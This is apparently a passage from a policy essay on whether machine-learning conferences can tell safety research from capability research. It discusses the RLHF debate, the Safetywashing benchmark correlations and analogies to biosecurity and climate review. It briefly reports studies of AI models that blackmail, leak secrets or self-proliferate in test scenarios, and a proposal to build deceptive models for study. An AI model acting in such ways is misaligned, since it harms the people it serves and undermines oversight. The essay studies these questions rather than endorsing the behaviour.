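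The assumption that reviewers catch 70% is generous. If forecasts and real contributions both follow a bell curve, the first row requires a correlation of about 0.55 between them. At the 0.16 that Cortes and Lawrence found for impact scores, the 3,000 papers with the highest forecasts would include about 13 of the 60 important ones, compared with six in a random 3,000. They measured only accepted papers, so the correlation for all submissions could be higher. But the fourth row, where half the flags are right, requires about 0.95. The average scores that the two NeurIPS committees gave the same papers in 2021 had a correlation of only 0.59.

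A low success rate would matter less if flagged papers were easy to check. Doctors use screening tests whose positive results are mostly wrong, because a second test can show which patients have the disease. If a conference sent the 3,036 flagged papers to a second group of equally good reviewers, and sent the papers that group flagged to a third, it would end up with about 51 papers, 21 of them important. It would have missed the other 39 of the 60 important papers. This assumes that each group makes its mistakes independently, which is unlikely when they all read the same small experiments. Dividing the 3,036 papers among ICML's 56 ethics reviewers would give each of them about 54 to check.

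The number 60 is invented. Barnett's list of pretraining innovations has only 36 entries from many years of research, but it is incomplete. If progress comes from thousands of small gains, as it mostly did in the NanoGPT speedrun, the last row may be the most realistic. Then nearly half the flags would be right, but each correct flag would catch a paper that added perhaps a few days of progress. The conference would also be holding up 4,800 papers, about one submission in six.

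### Whether AI could forecast better

All these figures describe human reviewers, and AI systems may become much better at predicting which papers will matter. They can already beat experts at choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models eight research problems of the kind AI companies work on. The model designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a fixed coding agent ran it on one H100 processor, with a limit of 40 processor-hours per problem. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each problem, and the best human attempt was the baseline.

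Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched that baseline with 2.3 times less computation (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. This measure of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final results, ignoring computation, has doubled more slowly, about every 15 months.

This skill differs from judging a finished paper. The models in TasteVal saw the result of each experiment and could correct a bad guess in the next one. Jaffe and Sherburn had also chosen problems that could be scored quickly and clearly. A reviewer makes one guess, and may not learn for years whether a company adopted the method in a training run thousands of times larger than the paper's experiments.

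But a model that runs experiments well could test a submission instead of guessing. Spending forty processor-hours on each of 30,000 papers would take 1.2 million hours, about three times what one study, ScaleRL, used. The tests would still miss gains that appear only at scale, and their results would depend on how well the model tuned the older method for comparison. Even so, they would give reviewers better evidence than a forecast, and they may soon be affordable.

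Models are worse at judging research when they can't run it. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers themselves. In *rTaste* (2026), Kanke had six models propose follow-up experiments to recent papers on language processing, forecast which would succeed and rank them. Another system then attempted all 415 experiments. The forecasts were more accurate than a simple base rate, but the evidence did not show that running a model's top-ranked experiment was better than running the first one it had written down.

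Other researchers have tried to predict citations from a finished paper, which is closer to a reviewer's task. *MIRAI* (2026) mentions an earlier system that worked from a paper's text and reached a correlation of 0.436 in computational linguistics. By the bell-curve calculation, a reviewer with that skill would place about 32 of the 60 important papers in the top 3,000. *TastyBench* tested whether the leading models of its time could predict how fast papers would gather citations and found them "quite bad" at it, though its creators suspect that citations are a poor measure of a project's value. *LLM4Impact* (2026) adds information on authors, institutions and place of publication. Double-blind review is meant to hide the authors and their institutions, and a flag that relied on them would partly single out papers for coming from famous laboratories.

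AI could also make reviewers more consistent. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models agree with each other more often than human committees do. Liu, Guo and colleagues used a language model to turn past reviews into a checklist, which cut the error in a paper ranking by more than half in a study with 20 people. They measured error against the ranking from the original NeurIPS reviews, not against what the papers later achieved. The checklist includes only criticisms that a reader can verify in the paper, such as a missing comparison, so it cannot cover whether companies will adopt a method.

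If models do learn to pick out the 60 papers, AI companies will have those models at least as early as conferences do, and a stronger reason to use them. A company could scan preprints every day for methods worth adopting and test the best ones months before reviewers decided whether to flag the papers.

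## Why safety research and capability research overlap

Reviewers who cannot forecast a paper's effect would not solve the problem by approving safety research and scrutinizing the rest, because a method works the same way whatever its inventors wanted it for. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, developed partly as safety research, helped turn language models into a mass-market product. Safety researchers still disagree about whether its safety benefits outweighed the risks of speeding up AI development.

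### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's opinions of its answers. Raters read two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Researchers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving every answer a score r. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is

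P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

The formula has no term for safety. The model learns to produce what raters prefer, which usually includes both refusals to give instructions for making a bomb and computer code that runs.

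Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explained that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system with human wishes is to have people evaluate its actions and train it toward the ones they rate highly. Most machine learning researchers at the time thought human judgements were too expensive for this. Christiano wanted to show that the basic version worked so that others could move on to the harder problem of supervising systems whose actions people cannot judge unaided.

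"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences," presented at NeurIPS in 2017, described using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on simulated robots and Atari games. A team at OpenAI finished a first version for language models in 2019, and the company later used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

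### The dispute over whether RLHF sped up AI

Christiano thinks the work on RLHF did more good than harm. He argues that other methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He also expects safety researchers' accidental contribution to capability to be small, because they are a small share of the field and are not trying to speed it up. His "wild" guess was that his own part in this work, including some early training of language models, brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

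Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum that hosted *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, disagreed with the post in its comments. He argued that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that most of its success came from RLHF. Christiano first found the $10 billion unreasonable, but accepted that it might be right as 2–5% of all AI investment, which Habryka put at $200–500 billion. They still disagreed about how much later powerful AI would arrive if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Christiano estimated one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated 8 to 16.

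Those figures are for ChatGPT as a whole, so Christiano and Habryka also had to decide how much to credit to RLHF. OpenAI had released two similar models, one trained on highly rated answers and the other with RLHF, and Christiano had seen only modest differences between them. That comparison is weak evidence, because OpenAI may have changed other things too. Habryka pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which became notorious in February 2023 for hostile conversations. Some commenters guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If they were right, RLHF was what made a chatbot good enough to sell, though another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained Sydney badly.

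The Sydney example also shows how safety work can speed up AI development without making any model more intelligent. A company cannot easily sell a chatbot that threatens its customers. Fixing that problem is safety work, and it also brings in revenue that can pay for larger training runs. An efficiency multiplier would not capture this effect, because the fix saves no computation.

Another commenter argued to Christiano that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, the work made no difference, and if they would not have, it sped up AI. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, since that is the main effect of most science. That is a fair answer, but it applies to harms as well as benefits. Developing RLHF earlier gave safety researchers more time to study its failures, and it also gave companies a product sooner.

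The case for RLHF depends on what safety researchers did with the extra time. Christiano conceded that the most compelling argument against the work's impact was that the more ambitious methods meant to build on RLHF, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, mostly didn't work with the models available then. He had underestimated the necessary model size by about a factor of 100. Researchers could perhaps have waited for larger models and lost little.

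Christiano also argued that holding back useful methods only delays progress, which would then come more abruptly. This assumes that people would eventually use the methods. One commenter objected that it would be better if everyone decided not to rush.

### Tests that turn into targets

Evaluations built for safety research can also help developers improve capability. GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer even with a search engine, was meant to help with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. That research needs questions whose answers most people cannot check. But a developer can use the same questions to find out which of two training recipes produces a model that is better at science, and GPQA is now a standard measure of capability.

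Christiano favours deliberately creating models that deceive their overseers, so that people can study the problem while it is small. A commenter objected that the most realistic examples would need the same abilities that will make future systems dangerous, so building them would advance those abilities.

### The benchmark-correlation test

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), from the Center for AI Safety and several universities, is the best-known attempt to separate safety from capability by measurement. It examines whether models do better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. The title is the paper's term for passing off capability gains as safety progress.

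They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The scores form a table B with one row per model and one column per benchmark, which they rescaled so that every column had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of columns along which the models differ most. Those weights are the vector PC₁, and a model's capability score is

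capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated

capabilities correlation = corr(capability score, safety score)

across all the models. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. It is 100% if both scores put the models in the same order and −100% if the orders are opposite. The table gives some of the results, with every safety score arranged so that higher means safer.

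| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for oversight research | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering expert science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
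| GCG | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, the benchmarks in the top five rows are capability tests. MT-Bench is the closest to what RLHF optimises, and a developer could improve its MT-Bench score just by training a larger model. The correlation in the last row is negative because more capable models answer questions more accurately on every subject, including weapons. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated closely with capability.

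Ren and colleagues concluded that verbal arguments are a poor guide to which research areas are really "safety", because equally plausible arguments had been made on both sides for nearly every area. This gives reason to doubt that a reviewer can settle the question by reading a paper's introduction.

### Why this sorts benchmarks and not papers

The correlation is measured across finished models that differ in size, training data and much else, while a paper usually changes one thing. For example, the Brier score, which combines a model's accuracy with how well its stated confidence matches that accuracy, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy across chat models. But a paper that compares two ways of correcting one model's confidence can report a real improvement in this score without adding any capability.

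A new training method might make a model harder to jailbreak and also better at mathematics. If a paper reported only the jailbreak result, it would look like pure safety work, because the jailbreak benchmark has a low correlation with general capability.

To classify a paper as safety or capability research, someone would have to train the same model with and without the method and measure both safety and capability. Ren and colleagues discuss a norm of holding the model fixed but doubt it would last, because researchers working on robustness to corrupted images once used measures that controlled for capability and later moved away from them. Many papers, such as those on optimizers like Muon, report no safety scores at all.

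### What later studies found

Researchers have mostly used the test to choose benchmarks, a task it suits well. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data and code to pick nine "safetywashing-proof" benchmarks. It then combined the scores from three jailbreak tests because they ranked the models in much the same order.

The largest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), supports the original finding. It ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for analysis. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. One question in a widely reported bias test says that Maria and John go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong.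 The right answer is that there is no way to tell. A sexist model might answer John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and the test's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

Desai and colleagues also found that how a benchmark is scored can matter more than its subject. Benchmarks that use an AI model as the judge tended to rank models similarly, whatever they were supposed to measure. A benchmark's correlation with capability may therefore partly reflect how it is scored.

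*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that a benchmark's correlation with capability can change greatly with the choice of score and models. Wang and colleagues audited benchmarks for AI agents, measuring capability with GPQA and MMLU, a general knowledge test. One benchmark asks a model to decide whether a recorded agent behaved unsafely. Its standard score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, but another score from the same answers, the share of harmless records that the model correctly called harmless, had a correlation of only 0.16. That second correlation had been 0.85 with the first nine models tested. Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models, so some of their milder results might also change with a different selection.

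The same audit measured how well models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. Among the first 21 models, the more capable ones did worse (−0.44). The relationship was weaker among 40 models (−0.16), but the uncertainty is large enough that the two may not differ.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models misbehave in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. But it measured capability by models' ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Ren and colleagues had classified that same rating, under its earlier name Chatbot Arena, as an alignment benchmark.

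The overlap may also be growing as definitions of safety change. Safety tests used to measure mainly whether a model refused harmful requests. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a move toward counting helpfulness as part of a safe answer, such as explaining why the model can't do what the user asked. That is probably better for users, but more capable models will also be better at it.

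### Alignment methods as tools for censors

Safety research can also contribute to harm without adding any capability, because a method that makes models follow good rules can make them follow bad ones. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community Is Unintentionally Building A Censor's Toolkit*, call alignment methods "purpose-agnostic tools". ICML (2026) gave the paper its Outstanding Position Paper Award.

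Developers control a model at three points. Before training, they filter the data, and a censor can filter out accounts of a massacre as easily as pornography. After the first stage of training, they use RLHF or written principles, and whoever chooses the raters or writes the principles decides what the model will defend. Once the model is running, they add hidden instructions and automatic filters, which are the easiest controls to change and the most superficial.

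Ball and Hackemann give examples of each point. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse to answer, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Changes to the hidden instructions of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, apparently moved its answers toward Musk's political views. Western models also give censored answers when users write in simplified Chinese, because the available text in that language has already been censored.

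Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that governments have other means, such as banning foreign models. They do not want alignment research to stop, since models without safeguards also hurt people. They ask for independent audits, competition between developers, and more candid impact statements. They criticise ICML's stock sentence for encouraging superficial statements.

A harmful application is much easier for a reviewer to recognise than a capability contribution, because it usually has a named use, known governments and companies that want it, and identifiable victims. A typical paper on improving RLHF would mention none of these, and would probably describe the work as making AI safer.

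### Whether the overlap makes any line arbitrary

One could conclude that safety research can't be reliably distinguished from capability research. Two well-informed people who agreed on most of the facts about ChatGPT gave estimates of its effect that ranged from one week to sixteen. Researchers have used the same voting site to measure both alignment and capability. Ren and colleagues add that incentives influence the labels, since companies want to look responsible and applicants want safety grants, and that a paper can count as safety research because a safety team wrote it. A conference that exempted safety papers from scrutiny would give authors another reason to call their work safety research.

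Although safety and capability research overlap, some work belongs mostly to one or the other. Nearly all of Muon's contribution is to lower the cost of training. A method for making a fixed model harder to jailbreak adds much less to general capability, and in the 2024 data more capable models were not better at resisting jailbreaks, so ordinary progress was not solving that problem. Ren and colleagues recommend working on problems that will persist as models grow. Someone would have to keep the list of such problems up to date, because in Wang and colleagues' larger panel of 41 newer models, the more capable ones resisted jailbreaks somewhat better (correlation 0.34).

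A safety researcher or funder choosing between projects can rely on differences of degree, because they only have to rank the options and can be wrong about some of them. Christiano defends RLHF this way, weighing a few days of acceleration against a foundation for later safety work. But a reviewer has to decide whether to flag a single finished paper, and the papers with the largest effects may be hard to classify as safety or capability research. RLHF was hard to classify in 2017, when the evidence for it came from simulated robots and Atari games.

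It might help to ask authors what they mean by alignment. Another ICML 2026 paper, summarised in Papernotes' *Position*, divides alignment into task reliability, social judiciousness and takeover avoidance, and argues that progress on one often undermines another. Work on task reliability is the most likely to add capability, because AI companies are trying to sell models that reliably do what their users ask.

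## How other fields review small contributions to a large harm

Reviewers in other fields also have to judge one project at a time when the harm depends on many projects or on what other people later do with the results. Medical ethics boards, biosecurity officials and environmental planners have worked on versions of this problem for decades and reached very different answers.

### Human-subjects review and its exclusion

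An institutional review board receives the plan for a study on people before the study begins. US boards follow federal regulations, which the Department of Health and Human Services publishes as *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). The central test is whether the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce.

Under US federal regulations (45 CFR 46.111(a)(2)), institutional review boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, as risks within their responsibility. *Institutional review board challenges related to community-based participatory research*, a case study on environmental toxins, quotes the full sentence from the regulation.

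If psychologists wanted to test which advertisements persuade people to take out expensive loans, an ethics board would check that the participants consented, that their answers stayed private and that the study did not put them in debt. It would not ask whether lenders might use the most persuasive advertisement on millions of people.

The exclusion has its roots in the 1970s, when the government was responding to scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Secretary's Interpretation of "Subject at Risk"* (1976) lists the dangers the rules were meant to address, including Tuskegee, psychosurgery and experiments in prisons. According to the Secretary, the department had never meant to protect people from the effects of research on social or economic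 change, so a trial that made some welfare recipients pay part of their medical bills did not put them "at risk" as the rules used the term.

In 1978 a national commission set up by Congress recommended that review boards consider only what might result from carrying out the research. The commission thought long-range effects might still matter to a university deciding whether to host a project, and that the board could advise on this, but it left the decision to the university.

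There are good reasons to keep boards from judging the long-range effects of research. In the toxins case study, a state health department controlled access to the cancer registry and might have had a stake in what the research found. A department that could block a study because of its likely effect on policy could suppress findings that embarrassed it. When the government proposed extending board review to research it did not fund, some researchers called the idea an intrusion on academic freedom and an unconstitutional restraint on speech (HHS 1981). The government dropped the proposal. The dispute was about funding, not long-range effects, but the researchers would have had more to object to if boards had also judged the consequences of ideas.

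Review boards would also be bad at predicting a project's impact. *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers*, a paper on research that uses health data and tissue, argues that nobody can fully evaluate that impact before the results exist. Few researchers can make a rigorous forecast, and board members may be unable to check one or unwilling to challenge a well-known colleague.

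Because of this exclusion, a board can count the importance of the knowledge in favour of a study but cannot count against it the harm people may do with that knowledge. Machine learning reviewers do something similar when they raise a paper's score because others are likely to build on it. The boards' rules also have few explicit provisions for people who are not subjects, according to *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, a paper by an HHS advisory committee. The main ones are a duty to report unexpected risks to "subjects or others" and some protection for fetuses and newborns.

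*The Need for IRB Leadership to Address the New Ethical Challenges* argues that review boards should start assessing how portable brain scanners, which let researchers work far from any hospital, affect society. A board could make a reasonable attempt at this because the scanner is a particular device with particular users. The same assessment would be harder for the Muon optimizer, a method for training neural networks, because it isn't tied to a particular device or group of users.

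ICML's clause on speculative uses and NeurIPS's exemption for generic optimizers resemble the human-subjects exclusion, but they still let reviewers raise these concerns. The conferences also haven't named anyone else who should consider them. If NeurIPS told reviewers that general capability was outside their responsibility, it would at least be clear that ethics review doesn't protect against uncontrollable AI, and people worried about that could look for another body to address it.

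### The bird flu papers

Biologists call research "dual-use" if it could be used to help people or to harm them. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as making a pathogen easier to transmit. The committee's work led to a national advisory board, which a few years later reviewed two experiments that clearly belonged on the list.

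H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from person to person. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each produced a virus that carried an H5 surface protein and spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier's team introduced a few mutations into H5N1, then passed the virus from ferret to ferret until it spread between them on its own. Kawaoka's team put a mutated H5 protein on the flu virus that had caused the 2009 pandemic. Both teams submitted their papers to leading journals.

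In December 2011 the advisory board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The next month, flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. Flu specialists meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing the papers in full. In March 2012 the advisory board read revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers came out in full that year.

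Anyone who read the abstracts could see what the teams had done, but the board had trouble deciding what to do about work that was already finished. Nobody had a system for sending the missing details only to the laboratories and health agencies that needed them. Fouchier had also described the results at a conference in September 2011, before the board made its recommendation. Even if reviewers had recognised Muon as a large capability contribution, they would have faced the same problem, because the method was already on a public website.

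### From a list of agents to a list of outcomes

In March 2012 the US government issued a policy that moved the check earlier, to when researchers apply for money or are still doing the work. The policy listed 15 agents and toxins, including Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and highly pathogenic bird flu, and seven effects much like those from 2004. A project needed special review if it used one of the listed agents or toxins and could reasonably be expected to produce one of the effects. A university official could check the first condition in a minute by reading the name of the agent.

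The lists missed a good deal. The viruses that cause SARS and MERS were not among the 15 agents, although the government suspended funding in 2014 for some experiments that could make them more dangerous. In 2001 Australian researchers who wanted a contraceptive vaccine for mice added an immune-system gene to mousepox and accidentally made a virus that killed even some vaccinated mice. Mousepox was not on the list, and neither was horsepox, a relative of smallpox that a privately funded Canadian team later assembled from pieces of DNA it had bought by mail.

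A policy published in May 2024 used a much longer list of agents and added a second category for pathogens that could cause a pandemic. On May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and required officials to revise or replace the policy. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* said that the order's list of covered activities resembled the earlier lists, but that it was unclear whether the old distinctions between types of research would survive.

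The replacement was due in September 2025 but did not appear. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) quoted the geneticist Bryce Nickels, who had reviewed drafts as a government contractor and saw no practical reason for the delay. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated July 20, and officials released it on July 28, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

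Federal agencies may no longer fund research that seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving one, if the research could also have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct one. If a study only has the potential for such an outcome, an agency can fund it after an independent review body has checked that it will not fall under the ban. A study has that potential if relevant experts would generally expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

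The government calls this a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) likewise contrasts it with earlier frameworks built around a limited list of pathogens. The policy drops only the list of agents. Its seven outcomes closely follow those of 2012 and now apply to any microorganism or toxin that can cause harm, which would include mousepox. Since nobody foresaw the mousepox result, the useful provision in that case would be the duty to stop work and report within 24 hours if a study unexpectedly seems to qualify as dangerous gain-of-function research.

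Enforcement relies on applicants to state honestly in writing whether their project qualifies. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year, and violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have issued their guidance and the new reviews exist, so the risk-based test has no track record yet. Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) worry that the restrictions will weaken preparation for future outbreaks.

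### Why biologists can use a list

A biologist applying for a grant has to name the organism and describe the experiment in enough detail for another biologist to recognise an attempt to make the organism more transmissible. Few laboratories can do the most dangerous work safely, and the government already regulates who may hold the worst agents.

The listed outcomes are also rare. Most biologists never try to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a rule against doing so affects almost no biology research. Under its 2017 guidance on the most dangerous enhanced pathogens, the health department reviewed only a handful of projects in the first five years. A rule against raising general capability, by contrast, would cover a large share of NeurIPS papers.

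Biology's lists mostly leave out general methods. The closest equivalents to Muon are cheaper DNA synthesis, better gene editing and faster sequencing, which all make it easier to build a dangerous virus even though their inventors work on no particular pathogen. The 2026 policy also does not prohibit purely computational research, even on software that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country or organisation of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group to monitor the combination of AI and biology.

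Biologists identified a dangerous kind of experiment near the end of the causal chain and review that, which doesn't solve the problem of incremental contributions. Some proposals for AI research also rely on lists. The same approach there would mean listing particular dangerous training runs or experiments and not reviewing most optimizer papers.

The biology rules also depend on public funding. The U.S. Government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop privately funded work. This gap is modest in biology, where research relies largely on grants, but it would be very large in AI, where companies fund the biggest experiments themselves.

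### Greenhouse gases and the tonne

Environmental assessment faces the problem most similar to that of thousands of small papers. A developer proposing a large project describes it and its likely environmental effects. The public then comments, and officials consider the assessment when they decide whether to approve the project. They can still approve a harmful project, but they must do so knowing its likely effects.

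US environmental regulations from 1978 required agencies to consider the combined impact of "individually minor but collectively significant" actions. This works well for a river. If a fifth factory wants to discharge warm water into it, the assessor can list the other four and work out whether the fish will survive the total heat. It is much harder for the climate, because the list would include every car, farm and power station on Earth.

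Climate scientists made the sum manageable with a common unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. Each gas has a global warming potential, which compares the warming from a tonne of it with the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide over a fixed period, usually 100 years:

CO₂ equivalent = sum over all gases of (tonnes of the gas × its global warming potential)

Over 100 years, methane from fossil fuels has a global warming potential of about 30, so a pipeline that leaks 1,000 tonnes of it has released the equivalent of 30,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Over 20 years the potential is about 80, because methane warms strongly but breaks down fairly quickly. Choosing the period therefore means deciding how much the near future matters. Governments agreed on 100 years for their national accounts, and assessors can use that period without debating it again for each project.

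Effective compute might become a similar unit for AI research, but it would be much harder to apply in advance. An engineer can estimate the emissions from burning a tonne of oil before anyone drills for it, whereas specialists still disagree about Muon after several companies have used it.

Having a unit to measure harm does not settle how much harm is too much. The Horse Hill case concerned an oil site in Surrey whose oil would have released more than ten million tonnes of carbon dioxide when burnt, over 20 years. If all of it were burnt in Britain at an even rate, it would use about 0.3% of the country's legal emissions limit for 2033 to 2037. An official could call that share negligible, and could say the same of hundreds of other projects that together broke the limit.

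### How far down the causal chain to look

The developer at Horse Hill wanted to pump oil from six wells. Its assessment covered only the greenhouse gases released at the site, roughly 140,000 tonnes, and Surrey County Council accepted it. Sarah Finch, who lived nearby, challenged the decision in court.

In *R (on the application of Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024), the UK Supreme Court ruled for Finch by three votes to two. Both sides agreed that the project's oil was certain to be refined and burned, and that an established method could estimate the emissions. Given those facts, the majority thought the emissions were effects of the project. According to Estates Gazette, Lord Leggatt wrote that this seemed "plain". It made no difference that the oil would be burned elsewhere or that someone else would refine it first.

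A lower court had worried that the same reasoning would require a steelworks to count the emissions of every car and aircraft that contained its steel. The majority disagreed. Steel has so many possible uses that an assessor might reasonably conclude that no meaningful estimate was possible, whereas people burn nearly all the oil from a well.

Lord Sales, dissenting, thought that emissions from burning the oil were a matter for national policy, and that a county council that blocked projects because of its own views would be taking over a decision that belonged to central government.

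A year later the US Supreme Court considered a similar question about an 88-mile railway in Utah, which would carry oil from the Uinta Basin to the national network, mainly to help producers sell more of it. The federal board that approves railways wrote a 3,600-page assessment, in which it noted the extra drilling and refining that might follow but did not analyse them in full. A lower court found this inadequate, and the Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*.

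In the opinions on FindLaw, Justice Kavanaugh and four colleagues held that an agency is not legally responsible for the effects of a separate project, even if that project is a foreseeable result of the one it approves. An agency that approves a highway need not assess a housing development that someone might later build beside it. The railway board also had no power over oil wells or refineries. Kavanaugh added that courts should generally accept an agency's reasonable decision about how far its review should extend.

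Justice Sotomayor and two other justices agreed with the result but gave a narrower reason. Railways must carry any lawful goods on reasonable request, so the board could not have rejected this railway because of what its customers would do with the oil. Since the board could not act on information about the oil's use, it did not have to collect it. Sotomayor also reported the board's estimate that the extra oil would cause between 0.04% and 0.1% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, depending on the market, where the upper figure is about Sweden's share.

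The two rulings rest on different laws and facts, and an oil well is more closely connected to the burning of oil than a railway that carries it. But the rulings also reflect a real disagreement. The British majority asked whether the later emissions were certain and measurable, while the American majority asked whether they came from somebody else's project.

Under the U.S. Supreme Court majority's approach, a conference could ignore Muon's contribution to superintelligence, because any dangerous system would come from a company's later training run, a separate project that NeurIPS does not control. Sotomayor's reasoning would be harder for a conference to use as an excuse. NeurIPS's program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, so they can't say that information about its contribution to later harm would be useless to them.

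Under the British test, an optimizer such as Muon looks a little like oil if we consider only general capability, since developers who adopt it will almost certainly use it to train models more cheaply. If we consider uncontrollable superintelligence, it is much more like steel, because it has many possible uses and nobody has an established method for estimating how much it adds to that risk.

Harms from AI capability also add up differently from harms from carbon emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes roughly the same warming whatever anyone else does, so each project's share of the damage is proportional to its emissions. A method that makes training 10% cheaper might contribute nothing to a loss of control over AI for years, and then help one company train a system that nobody can shut down. Even if reviewers agreed on a unit of capability, they would not know how much danger each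 unit added.

Lord Sales could leave the regulation of emissions from burning oil to central government partly because Britain has national limits on emissions. No government has set a similar limit on general AI capability, so a machine learning conference could not leave that issue to governments on the same grounds.

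## Proposed tests for capability research, tried on the three papers

No government limits general AI capability, but researchers have drafted rules that would. They wrote most of them for treaties or for authors assessing their own work, so a conference would have to adapt them. Each adapted test below has a question for the reviewer to answer and a rule for deciding. The papers to be tested are Muon (the optimizer), ScaleRL (the recipe and forecast for reinforcement learning) and SWE-RL (the method for training models to repair software).

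### Refusing work that aims at superintelligence

The simplest rule would copy the NeurIPS clause on weapons. A conference would refuse research whose primary goal is to build superintelligence and allow everything else. Reviewers would only need to know a paper's goal, which authors normally explain in the introduction.

Banning superintelligence by name has wide support. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement calling for a ban until scientists broadly agree that developing superintelligence is safe. Miotti (2026) made a similar case in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, on behalf of the campaign group ControlAI.

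All three papers pass. Jordan and colleagues wanted faster training, Khatri and colleagues wanted to predict how reinforcement learning scales, and Wei and colleagues wanted a model that repairs software. The closest thing to a violation is in Moonshot AI's report on the Muon optimizer, whose first sentence mentions progress toward artificial general intelligence, but Moonshot could delete that sentence without changing the optimizer.

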